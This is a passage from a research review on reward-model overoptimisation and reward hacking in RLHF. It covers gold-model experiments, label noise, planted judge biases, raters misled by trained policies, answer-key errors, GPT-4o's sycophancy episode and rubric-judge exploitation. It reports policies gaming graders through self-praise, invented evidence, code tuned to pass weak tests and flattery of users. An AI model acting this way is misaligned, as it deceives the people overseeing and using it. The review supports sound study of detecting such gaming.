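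The comparisons in the 2022 study were perfectly consistent, which human comparisons never are. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with public models and flipped 25% of the labels in the proxy's training data. They chose that figure because human annotators typically agree on only 60–75% of comparisons. If two raters err independently, each one's error rate is lower than the rate at which they disagree. Agreement of 75% implies that each errs on about 15% of pairs, and agreement of 60% implies about 28%. A flip rate of 25% is therefore towards the noisy end of the range of human error rates.

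The flips affected only the proxies' training. The 7-billion-parameter gold model still graded the policy's answers without error, so the noise made the proxies worse but did not affect the measurement. If an experiment used human labels for both training and grading, noise would also distort the gold score in the ways described in the previous section.

Label noise made overoptimisation much easier to see. Coste and colleagues could run best-of-n only up to 12,500 answers. Within that range, they found it hard to observe a fall in the gold score with clean labels, but the fall appeared with noisy ones. A study that trains its proxies on clean labels and searches only modestly may therefore miss overoptimisation that a developer using human labels would encounter.

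They used the set-up to test a remedy for overoptimisation. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and gave each answer the lowest of the five scores, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Under best-of-n, neither version overoptimised, and final gold scores were higher than with a single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Simply averaging the five scores did not prevent overoptimisation with noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the remedy also needed a small KL penalty. Without the remedy, the KL penalty had to be twenty times larger to stop the gold score from declining, and it limited how high the score rose.

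*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that real labelling errors cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts, whereas random flips are spread evenly. It estimates noise of only 6% in UltraFeedback, a public dataset labelled by language models, and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, labelled by people and models together. Aouad and colleagues made their noise more realistic than random flips by drawing each label from the Bradley–Terry formula, so that a pair of answers 0.2 points apart on the gold score gets the wrong label 45% of the time and a pair 3 points apart only 5%. A third of all labels were wrong, yet the peak gold score still grew at about the same √log M rate, with a slightly looser fit. The wrong labels fell mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, where a mistake does little harm.

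### Does an accurate proxy resist overoptimisation?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it ranks the answers in the same order as the label. Measuring accuracy takes far less work than training a policy and grading the results. If accuracy predicted overoptimisation, developers could do without many gold labels.

Gao and colleagues suspected that proxies with equal validation loss, which is closely related to accuracy, would withstand optimisation equally well, and they found weak evidence that this was true. Coste and colleagues found a counterexample among five proxies that differed only in their random seed. Optimising against the proxy with the highest loss did not lead to overoptimisation, while optimising against others with lower losses did.

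Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether a proxy's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained on it. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter base, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the proxy's accuracy against the gold model and how much a policy optimised against the proxy gained in gold score, as a fraction of the gain from optimising against the gold model itself. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. More accurate proxies therefore tended to produce better policies, but policies trained on equally accurate proxies could still differ widely in gold score.

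If noise were the only problem, accuracy would tell a developer everything. Wen and colleagues worked out the relation numerically for normally distributed scores and noise, and it reduces to a short formula. For a proxy with accuracy a, each extra point of proxy score brings

sin²(π(a − ½))

points of gold score on average. An accuracy of 65% gives 0.21 points, 75% gives 0.50 and 90% gives 0.90. The real pairs included clear exceptions to this relation. With one model as gold, gold scores hardly fell however hard best-of-n pushed. With another as gold, one trained on data with 15% of its labels flipped, they fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy to those in the first case.

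One reason is that accuracy averages over ordinary pairs of answers, while optimisation selects for the answers that score highest. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy best predicted the outcome of reinforcement learning when they measured it on pairs whose better answer ranked near the top. Testing five answers to each prompt instead of two also raised the correlations, but only slightly, from about 0.64 to at most 0.69.

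Accuracy also falls only slightly under the kind of label noise that leads to overoptimisation. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing 25% of the training labels with random ones lowered a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 84.3% to 80.4%. This noise is milder than the noise Coste and colleagues used, because a random label is sometimes right. Still, a developer who saw a four-point drop might not expect much overoptimisation.

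A proxy that ranks answers well can also be a poor training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the true reward rises slowly if the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the starting policy writes. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the policy on the comparisons themselves and have no separate reward model to test. Wang and colleagues report in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that direct preference optimisation degrades in a similar way at high KL divergence.

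Better tests may make a reward model's accuracy a better predictor of how the policy trained on it performs. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) recommend many comparisons per prompt, answers from a variety of models, and pairs that differ in little except correctness. But they also found that a test that tracked overoptimisation extremely closely was worse at predicting some aspects of the policy's performance. For now, a developer who wants to know whether a policy has overoptimised has to grade that policy's own outputs.

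### A judge with a planted bias

The proxies in these experiments picked up their flaws in training, so nobody knew in advance what a policy would exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the flaw themselves. In their testbed, CHERRL, one judge grades each answer against a rubric and a second judge looks for a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise of the answer by itself. The reward is

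proxy score = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

where the clean score is the first judge's grade, from 0 to 1, and the bonus is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 otherwise. Both judges are copies of Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy is the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

They planted four biases, one at a time, in training on health questions and on instruction following. In six of the eight runs the policy learned to exploit the bias. In the other two, the proxy and clean scores stayed close together, probably because the feature was so rare on that task that the policy never discovered its value. The starting point of hacking varied widely:

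| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio in first 60 steps | Hacking begins at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Polite closing tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Favoured phrase | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Favoured words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Rigid format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio shows whether a feature is more common in good answers (above 1) or bad ones (below 1) early in training. On both tasks, the policy found a bias sooner when the feature tended to appear in good answers. Ordinary training then rewards the feature along with the good work, so the feature spreads. Each task had only three runs, but the order was the same when Wang and colleagues varied the size of the bonus in two of the runs. A larger bonus also made hacking start sooner. For the favoured phrase on health questions, hacking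 began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.

The proxy–gold gap here measures how common the trick has become, not how much quality has suffered. The proxy score differs from the clean score only by the bonus, so the gap is exactly 0.5 times the share of answers in which the second judge finds the feature. A gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers contain it. Wang and colleagues date the start of hacking by this gap, with thresholds between 0.08 and 0.12, together with the share of top-scoring answers that show the feature. An answer counts as top-scoring if its proxy score is at least 0.99. The bonus makes the second condition easier to meet, because an answer with the feature needs a clean score of only 0.49, while an answer without it needs 0.99.

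Two of the paper's authors checked the clean judge by grading answers from 24 evaluation steps, half each, using the judge's own rubrics. The mean absolute difference between their scores and the judge's was 0.095. This disagreement is about as large as the thresholds for the gap, but it can't affect the gap because the clean score cancels out. It only slightly affects the estimate of when hacking occurs, through the choice of top-scoring answers.

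The error matters more for the claim that quality stalled or fell while the proxy score rose, because that claim depends on the clean score. If 0.095 is the typical random error on a single answer, averaging 100 answers reduces it to about 0.01. Constant leniency would cancel out in any comparison between two training steps. The comparison would be misleading if the judge was accurate early in training but became 0.095 too generous or too harsh once the answers were full of self-praise or stock phrases. On HealthBench, the benchmark behind the health questions, the policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4%, while the policies that learned to exploit a favoured phrase, a polite tone and self-praise scored 44.4%, 43.2% and 36.1%. A drift of 0.095 is 9.5 points on this scale, larger than two of the three losses.

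An average of absolute differences can't distinguish these cases, because it drops the sign of each error and combines early and late steps. Wang and colleagues could distinguish them by reporting the signed error separately for steps before and after hacking began. Without those figures, the human check supports using the clean judge as a rough guide to quality, but not for measuring changes of a few points.

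The clean score also differs from a gold label because it is part of the reward. If the policy learns to fool the clean judge, both scores rise and the gap between them doesn't change. Wang and colleagues call the score "unbiased" only in the sense that it contains no planted bonus. CHERRL reliably detects when a policy exploits the planted flaw, but it doesn't detect other exploits.

Such a record is useful for testing detectors. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that reads training logs, without access to the clean score, and estimates the step at which a trick takes hold. Over the six runs, its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which read the policy's reasoning at 16 fixed points in each run, flagged nothing in three of the six.

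### What a declared truth leaves out

In the 2022 design, any divergence between the curves comes from the proxy, because the gold model's scores are correct by definition. This lets researchers vary one thing at a time, such as the proxy's size or the noise in its training data, and score tens of thousands of answers per prompt. They still use the design for these reasons, as in a March 2026 study of judges that reason before they grade. Strictly speaking, the design measures how well one model imitates another under optimization pressure.

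Gao and colleagues say the main limitation is the difference between the gold label and what people actually want. Their riddle shows how large that difference can be. The best of 30,000 answers claimed that a pothole lets water into its cavity and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55, above the 0.48 it gave "A sponge". Because the experiment treats the gold score as the truth, the pothole counts as the better answer, and a policy that switched to it from "A sponge" would count as having improved. Single answers are much noisier than the averages behind the curves, but any systematic bias of this kind in the gold model would carry into the averages and be treated as truth.

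Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may be correlated. Their policy, proxies and gold model all came from the GPT-3 family, and any flaws these models share would shrink the measured gap. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues liken shared pretraining to the revolving door, in which people move between a regulator and the firms it oversees. Aouad and colleagues reduced the risk of shared flaws by pairing a gold model built on Llama with proxies built on Qwen, though models from different developers can still share some flaws.

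A gold model's peculiarities can also make reward hacking look worse than it is. If the gold model rewards features that people don't value and the proxy didn't learn to reward, a policy that loses those features will get a lower gold score without getting worse. Wen and colleagues' design is especially vulnerable to this because a model trained on partly flipped labels can serve as gold for a proxy trained on cleaner ones. The proxy may then be closer to human preferences than the gold model is. The falling gold scores they saw with one such gold model may partly reflect that model's errors.

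Because these errors can widen or narrow the gap, the fitted coefficients are specific to the models that produced them. The general shape is better supported, since Coste and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with different models and data. But even the shape may not hold for more capable policies. Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may break down if policies become able to actively manipulate a grader, which they thought the models in their study could not do.

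## Human raters as the reference

Researchers measured overoptimisation with human raters before they used a gold model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, or roughly 35 words. They trained a reward model on hired raters' comparisons of summaries, then trained a policy on the reward model's score.

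To see how far a policy could push the reward model's score before the score became useless, the researchers trained a series of policies against an early version of the reward model, each with a different KL penalty. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the posts' authors. The gold score was the share of comparisons the policy won. The Bradley–Terry formula converted the reward model's scores into a predicted preference rate on the same scale.

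Raters liked the summaries better after light optimisation. As optimisation increased, their preference fell further below the reward model's prediction, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with their choices. One over-trained policy had moved about 250 nats from its starting point, compared with 18 and 14 for the two policies that Stiennon and colleagues finally adopted.

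They ran a similar test on ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. When best-of-n selected for ROUGE, human preference peaked earlier and much lower than when it selected for a reward model. ROUGE also became less accurate as the policies improved. It agreed with raters on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models trained only to imitate people, but on about 50% of those from policies trained on human feedback, which is no better than chance. The reward models still agreed with raters on 62%.

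### Agreement is not accuracy

Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgement, and hired raters because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. In an earlier project they built on, the raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, so the model produced text that the raters liked but the researchers thought was fairly poor.

The 2020 team therefore supervised its raters closely and dismissed the weakest. Raters went through paid training, wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Most batches also included comparisons between the starting model's summaries and those written by the posts' original authors. The raters' preference between these two fixed sources stayed about the same over the months, which suggests that their standards did not drift.

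On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. In the data used to train the reward model, two raters agreed on 72% of pairs. If raters err independently, 72% agreement implies that each is wrong on about 17% of pairs.

Two other results from the study fit this estimate. If three such raters vote, the majority should be wrong on 7 or 8% of pairs and should agree with a researcher on about 78%. The observed agreement was 77%, up from 72% for a single rater. In another test, some raters made small edits to improve a summary, and other raters preferred the edited version to the original 84% of the time.

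Independent rater errors flatten the human curve without changing its direction. In the main evaluation, raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the original authors' summaries in 61% of comparisons. For an imitation-trained model ten times as large, the figure was 43%. Raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 16% and a J of 0.68. Dividing the 18-point difference by 0.68 gives about 27 points, the difference that raters who made no errors would have reported.

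Calculations of this kind cannot detect a mistake that every rater makes. If two raters overlook the same flaw in 30% of outputs and judge the rest correctly, they agree every time but are right only 70% of the time. The edited summaries suggest that raters may share a preference for longer summaries. When the improvement made a summary shorter, raters preferred it only 76% of the time. The trained policies had learned to write longer summaries, and adjusting for length lowers the rate at which raters preferred them by about 5 percentage points. Whether that difference reflects rater error depends on how much a reader values brevity.

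Raters can also disagree without any of them being wrong. In one post, a woman with no mother in her life worries that she will cry in front of her future mother-in-law while shopping for a wedding dress. One summary described her as having doubts about trying on dresses, which she never said. The other mentioned only the fear of crying and left out most of the post. Four raters chose the first and three the second. Stiennon and colleagues picked this example to illustrate a trade-off between accuracy and coverage, and counting votes can't determine how much weight each should get. Researchers who discussed their comparisons with each other reached about 95% agreement, which shows that they could arrive at a common standard, although discussion can also lead a group to agree on a wrong answer.

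### Raters checked against known answers

A summary has no answer key, so the 2020 study could not measure how often all its raters were wrong together. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known answers. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Stiennon and colleagues also used. Wen, Zhong and colleagues are a different group from the Wen, Lou and colleagues who tested reward-model accuracy.

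The first task was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had settled the correct answer to each question. The policy had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The second task was APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed all of its tests.

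Wen and colleagues trained policies with 7 billion parameters in three ways. For question answering, one reward model imitated people's verdicts on arguments of this type (the "task-specific" reward), and another learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' replies (the "general" reward). For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This mimicked a human check, because people checking programs in a pilot study wrote 2.4 simple tests on average.

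They hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the arguments, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and kept 35 after a trial that removed people who just agreed with the model. They recruited 20 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs and kept 10, after removing careless ones and some who submitted what looked like a chatbot's answers. The argument raters had three minutes and could read the whole passage, while the program raters had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts, up to $9 for a confident, correct verdict on a program. They did not know whether an output came from the policy before or after training, and none of them saw the same question twice.

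| Setting | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong outputs accepted | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Training barely changed the share of correct outputs, but raters approved more outputs after training in all three settings. The third column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a shift towards harder questions cannot explain the rise in approval.

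Carelessness is not a good explanation either. Error rates rose for 71% of the raters in the task-specific setting, 76% in the general setting and 90% in programming, so the result was not due to a few gullible raters. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it. The raters of arguments used their full three minutes in both cases.

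The raters' written reasons help explain what changed. Before training, the policy often invented irrelevant evidence, or started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, it invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and argued consistently. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up reading them and relied on tests, which the programs passed. In one case, the trained policy's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The program the policy wrote for the same problem before training passed 58% of the official tests, but was easier to recognize as wrong because it failed the rater's first test.

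### Why the human score rose

These errors are policy-dependent because the same raters' error rates changed with the outputs. Specificity in the error formula dropped by 0.24 in both question-answering settings and by 0.18 in programming, more than the 0.15 drop that reversed the result in the worked example.

In the programming task, this can explain most of the 14-point rise in approval. About 65% of the policy's programs were wrong, so if raters accept 18 more out of every hundred wrong programs, approval rises by about 12 points with no change in quality. A researcher who used these raters' judgments as gold labels would have seen the proxy and gold scores rise together and concluded that training had worked.

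For question answering, the raters were nearly useless as a reference. When half of the outputs are correct, J equals one minus twice the error rate. In the general setting, where accuracy was near half, J fell from about 0.18 to 0.04, so even a large improvement in the policy would barely have changed the human score. If accuracy was also near half in the task-specific setting, J fell from 0.14 to about −0.17, and a negative J means that the human score falls when the policy improves.

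Human raters could also miss real progress. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies directly on correctness and had raters judge their outputs on 160 of the questions. The policies became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the passages, raters were often unsure because training had rewarded the right choice without rewarding the argument for it. The share of wrong outputs that raters accepted grew far less than it had under the imperfect rewards.

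In the programming study, raters' verdicts on the same programs had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the full set of tests. If their mistakes had been independent, the correlation between two raters would have been 0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24. Most of their agreement therefore came from accepting and rejecting the same programs for reasons unrelated to whether the programs worked. The reward based on the two easiest tests predicted the raters' verdicts better than correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59, so a policy trained on that reward was in effect trained on the raters' mistakes.

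### Did flaws in the training cause the effect?

Wen and colleagues presented their training as ordinary practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disagreed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The reward models for question answering were not given the passage, so their scores could reflect how convincing an argument was but not whether it was true. The policy received only the beginning of each passage, cut to fit a 482-token input. Given the full and shortened texts, GPT-4o classified about 86–88% of the questions as no longer answerable. Policies that Chandna and colleagues trained with the original code ended up giving a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

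They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both it and the policy the whole passage. They also switched to a newer base model and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original policy's accuracy had stayed near 50%. In another run, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but withheld the passage again. Accuracy hardly improved, but it also didn't fall as the reward rose, so part of the original result seems to have depended on the older model or on having it answer without reasoning first.

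Wen and colleagues defend their choices in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that a reward model without the passage resembles a rater who has no time to check a long text. Chandna and colleagues answer that a developer would consider both serious bugs, and that the original paper mentions neither.

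The critique is convincing about how often such policies arise. A policy that cannot find the right answer can improve only by becoming more persuasive, and when the policy could find the answer, training made it more accurate. The study is therefore weak evidence that standard training teaches models to mislead people. It is still good evidence about raters, who had the full passage and made real mistakes, more of them on the trained policy's outputs. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so we cannot tell from their result how well raters would have judged the more accurate policy.

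The programming task also deserves more weight than the reading task. Most adults need about a quarter of an hour to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, and the raters had three minutes. They were wrong more than 40% of the time before any training, and few researchers would accept such raters as a gold standard. The programmers began with an error rate of 31% and could run the code, yet their error rate still rose to 50%, a loss of about three-quarters of their advantage over guessing. The technical problems with their task were milder. The software truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the policy towards the dense code that raters found hard to read.

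### Hindsight and AI assistance

Wen and colleagues did not vary their raters' skill or time, and they suggest that others should. One way to get better verdicts from ordinary people is to ask them once they know how the advice turned out. *RLHS* (2025) trained one policy on feedback given after a simulation of the consequences and another on ordinary immediate feedback, then tested both on people recruited online, in sessions of about five minutes. The policy trained on hindsight feedback served them better by the study's measure of true utility, and they also rated it higher in hindsight. This suggests collecting gold labels after the outcome is known, for tasks whose outcome arrives soon enough.

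Another option is to give raters an AI assistant, but its help can mislead them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked people to judge answers, exactly half of which were correct, and gave them a personal stake in judging well. They accepted more answers when they also saw the model's reasoning or an explanation it wrote afterwards. Misplaced trust was especially high when the explanation argued only for the answer. It was lowest when the explanation gave points for and against, and the share of answers people accepted was then closest to half. The one-sided explanations resemble the arguments in the question-answering study, where the policy wrote both the answer and the case for it. A researcher collecting gold labels can therefore reduce the risk by hiding the policy's justification or by showing raters an opposing one.

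AI assistance is also least reliable where raters need it most. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) had people check whether statements were factual and studied the examples on which an AI rater was less confident. On these examples, the AI was significantly less accurate than the people it was supposed to assist. Its search results and verified quotations might help a rater even when its conclusion is wrong, which is a reason to test the form of help separately from the AI's verdict.

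### Errors in answer keys

The studies so far test raters against an answer key that is assumed to be correct. But people write the keys too, and some of the keys are wrong. Stiennon and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied their models to CNN and Daily Mail articles, whose standard reference summaries are short highlights from the news sites. Their raters gave these references an average score of 5.54 out of 7, lower than the 6.23 they gave the first three sentences of each article.

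The researchers suspected a mistake and read the 20 of the 143 cases in which raters had preferred the opening sentences by at least three points. In 13 of them, the reference left out a key point, usually because the highlights assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10, it contained information not in the article. The raters had judged reasonably, and the references were poor. The opening sentences were also 50% longer, which explained some of the overall difference, but a small advantage remained after adjusting for length. A metric such as ROUGE, which scores resemblance to the reference, would reward the same omissions.

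Gupta and Joshi collect audits of the references used to train and test models. In HumanEval, a set of hand-written programming problems, 11% of the official solutions are wrong. About 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a large collection of human verdicts on individual steps in mathematical solutions. In one sample of problems that ask for a database query to answer a plain-English question, 62% had annotation errors. Another study deliberately built a set of wrong labels from model answers that had been marked wrong, but 16% of those answers were right. They had been marked wrong because the answer key was incomplete or the software failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

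Labels based on formal proof can still be wrong. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person or a model has to write that statement to match the intended problem. An audit of five Lean benchmarks reported 4,833 findings. Some statements were empty, which made scores too high, and others were impossible to prove, which made them too low.

A stricter reference isn't always more accurate, either. The original tests of MBPP, another programming benchmark, accepted 15% of one set of programs that an extended set of tests rejected. Researchers inspected such programs and found that only about half were wrong. Anyone who took the extended tests as gold would have counted the other half as the policy's mistakes.

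Errors in an answer key matter more as policies improve. Suppose that the key is wrong on 11% of questions, that these are no harder than the rest, and that a policy's wrong answers never match the key. A policy that is right 40% of the time then scores about 36%, and only 7% of the answers marked wrong are actually right. A policy that is right 98% of the time scores 87%, and 84% of the answers marked wrong are actually right. A researcher can therefore treat a mismatch as the policy's error when the policy is weak, but it makes sense to check the key first when the policy is very strong.

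*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics from specialists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The graders first thought that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several of them wrong. When they consulted the specialists again, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with the model's. The model's final score, with web access, was 49 out of 50.

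The corrections are credible because Chandra and colleagues turned formulas into specific, hard-to-guess numbers, so a corrected calculation is unlikely to match the model's answer by chance. They also used numbers to avoid relying on a language model to decide whether two formulas were equivalent.

Checking only the disagreements, however, can raise the model's score but not lower it, because the check finds specialist errors that were counted against the model and misses any that the model shares. Some of the specialists had also used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared errors a little more likely. A fairer audit would also re-derive a random sample of the answers that matched. Two of the problems did not fully specify their conventions, and Chandra and colleagues adjusted the grading key to accept the choices they saw in the models' answers.

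### When users and expert testers disagree

Human references can also conflict, and a company then has to decide which to believe. OpenAI faced this choice in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

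Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small number of users in a trial (an A/B test) seemed to like the new version. But some of the expert testers, employees who talk with each new model at length, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also had no pre-release evaluation that measured sycophancy. It gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

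The account also helps explain why user ratings failed as a reference. Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The A/B test used the same kind of ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. User ratings were therefore part of the proxy score and no longer an independent check on it. If people tend to reward agreement, training on their ratings makes a policy more agreeable, and a test based on their ratings counts that as an improvement. The new reward did not use the expert testers' impressions.

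OpenAI believes that the new reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and does not report training runs that separate the causes. The episode also does not show that experts are generally better judges than users. The testers reported a vague unease but gave no scores to compare with the A/B results, and OpenAI does not say how often similar unease about earlier models had proved unfounded. OpenAI has since promised to let such qualitative warnings block a release even when the A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

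## Training runs graded by stronger models

Researchers have to grade a policy many times during training to find when it starts to go wrong, and people are too slow for that. Mahmoud and colleagues graded 300 answers at every 25th training step, against rubrics with about 26 criteria each. A run of 475 steps therefore requires roughly 150,000 verdicts, which would take one person 2,500 hours at a minute each. The team used stronger models instead, as several other recent studies do.

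### The two-judge protocol

In these studies, a weaker judge provides the reward during training by grading every answer the policy writes. At regular intervals, the researchers have the policy answer a fixed set of prompts outside its training data, and both the weaker judge and a stronger one grade those answers. Both judges grade the same answers with the same rubrics, so any difference between the two scores must come from the judges' verdicts.

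The gold judge should preferably come from a different developer than the training judge. *Autorubric* (2026) reports results on 81 prompts for a policy trained with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as its judge. When Gemini 3 Flash also graded the results, the policy improved by 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini graded them, the improvement was 0.023, and the number of perfect scores rose only from 25 to 26. Some of the difference may be chance, because GPT-5.4-mini graded a new set of answers.

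Which judge counts as strong depends on the study. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the gold judge and models with only 1.7 billion parameters as training judges. Policies trained by judges that gave a verdict without first reasoning ended with very high rewards but very low gold scores. Mahmoud and colleagues instead used GPT-OSS-120B as a training judge and a panel of larger models as the gold judge.

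### The exploitation rate

The experiment had four main runs, two in medicine and two in science. All four started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used the same training settings. In each field, GPT-4o-mini was the training judge for one run and GPT-OSS-120B for the other. The reference panel was GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro from Google and Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic. The gold score counted a criterion as met only if all three models accepted it.

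To separate real progress from mistakes by the training judge, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge accepts at one checkpoint but did not accept 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = Σ (w · N · R) / Σ (w · N)

Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the criterion is newly credited and 0 otherwise, and R is 1 if all three panel members reject it and 0 otherwise. The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt.

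Suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. The panel of three models unanimously accepts the first, unanimously rejects the second, and votes two to one against the third. Only unanimous rejections count, so the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. A majority vote would have made it 50%. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore describe their rates as lower bounds, although the rates would be too high if all three models were too strict in the same way.

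| Field and training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Wrongly accepted criteria before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39% → 65% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63% → 75% |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28% |

The two middle columns compare each training judge with the panel's majority on the untrained model's answers, as a share of all criteria. GPT-4o-mini's error rate of 10.3% is compatible with a starting exploitation rate of 39% because the panel accepted only about a quarter of the medical criteria at that stage, so roughly a third of what GPT-4o-mini accepted was already wrong. Most of the initial 39% is therefore the judge's ordinary error rate, and only the increase can be evidence that the policy learned to exploit the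 judge.

Part of the increase could have causes other than growing exploitation. Once real improvement slows, few correct credits remain to be won, so mistakes make up a larger share of the new ones. Some criteria also gain and lose credit as the wording of the answers varies. Two other results suggest that exploitation was growing. The proxy score kept rising while the gold score stayed flat, so wrong credits were accumulating and not just replacing one another. The rate also showed no upward trend under GPT-OSS-120B. Larger policies showed the same pattern as small ones. In medical runs with 14 and 32 billion parameters, GPT-4o-mini's exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

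Mahmoud and colleagues sorted all 53,447 wrong credits by type. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, for example by naming two items where the rubric required three. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

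This breakdown is not a check on the panel, because GPT-5.4, a panel member, wrote the descriptions behind it. GPT-5.4 was told to explain why the training judge had failed and was given no option to report that the judge was right. The grading instructions also require an answer to meet every part of a criterion, so some of the "exploited" criteria come from answers that did most of what the rubric required.

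### The same judges without the rubric

The medical run with GPT-OSS-120B shows that judge errors are not the whole problem, so a better judge is not enough to solve it. The run's exploitation rate stayed low and its gold score kept improving. Yet this is the run in which the panel chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but the starting model's on 78.4% without it.

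For the comparison without the rubric, each judge model was given both answers in both orders and rated them from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. After training, the policy's rating rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance, 0.85 for factual correctness and 0.15 for safety. Its overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89. Each of the three judge models preferred the starting model on at least 68% of prompts. The two ways of judging gave opposite winners on 312 of the 432 prompts where neither produced a tie, and the trained policy won under the rubric in 304 of those 312.

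The likely cause is that the training rubrics mostly reward including things. The policy's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The share of criteria met rose most for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, from 26% to 60%, but the judges who worked without the rubric rated the answers slightly less safe.

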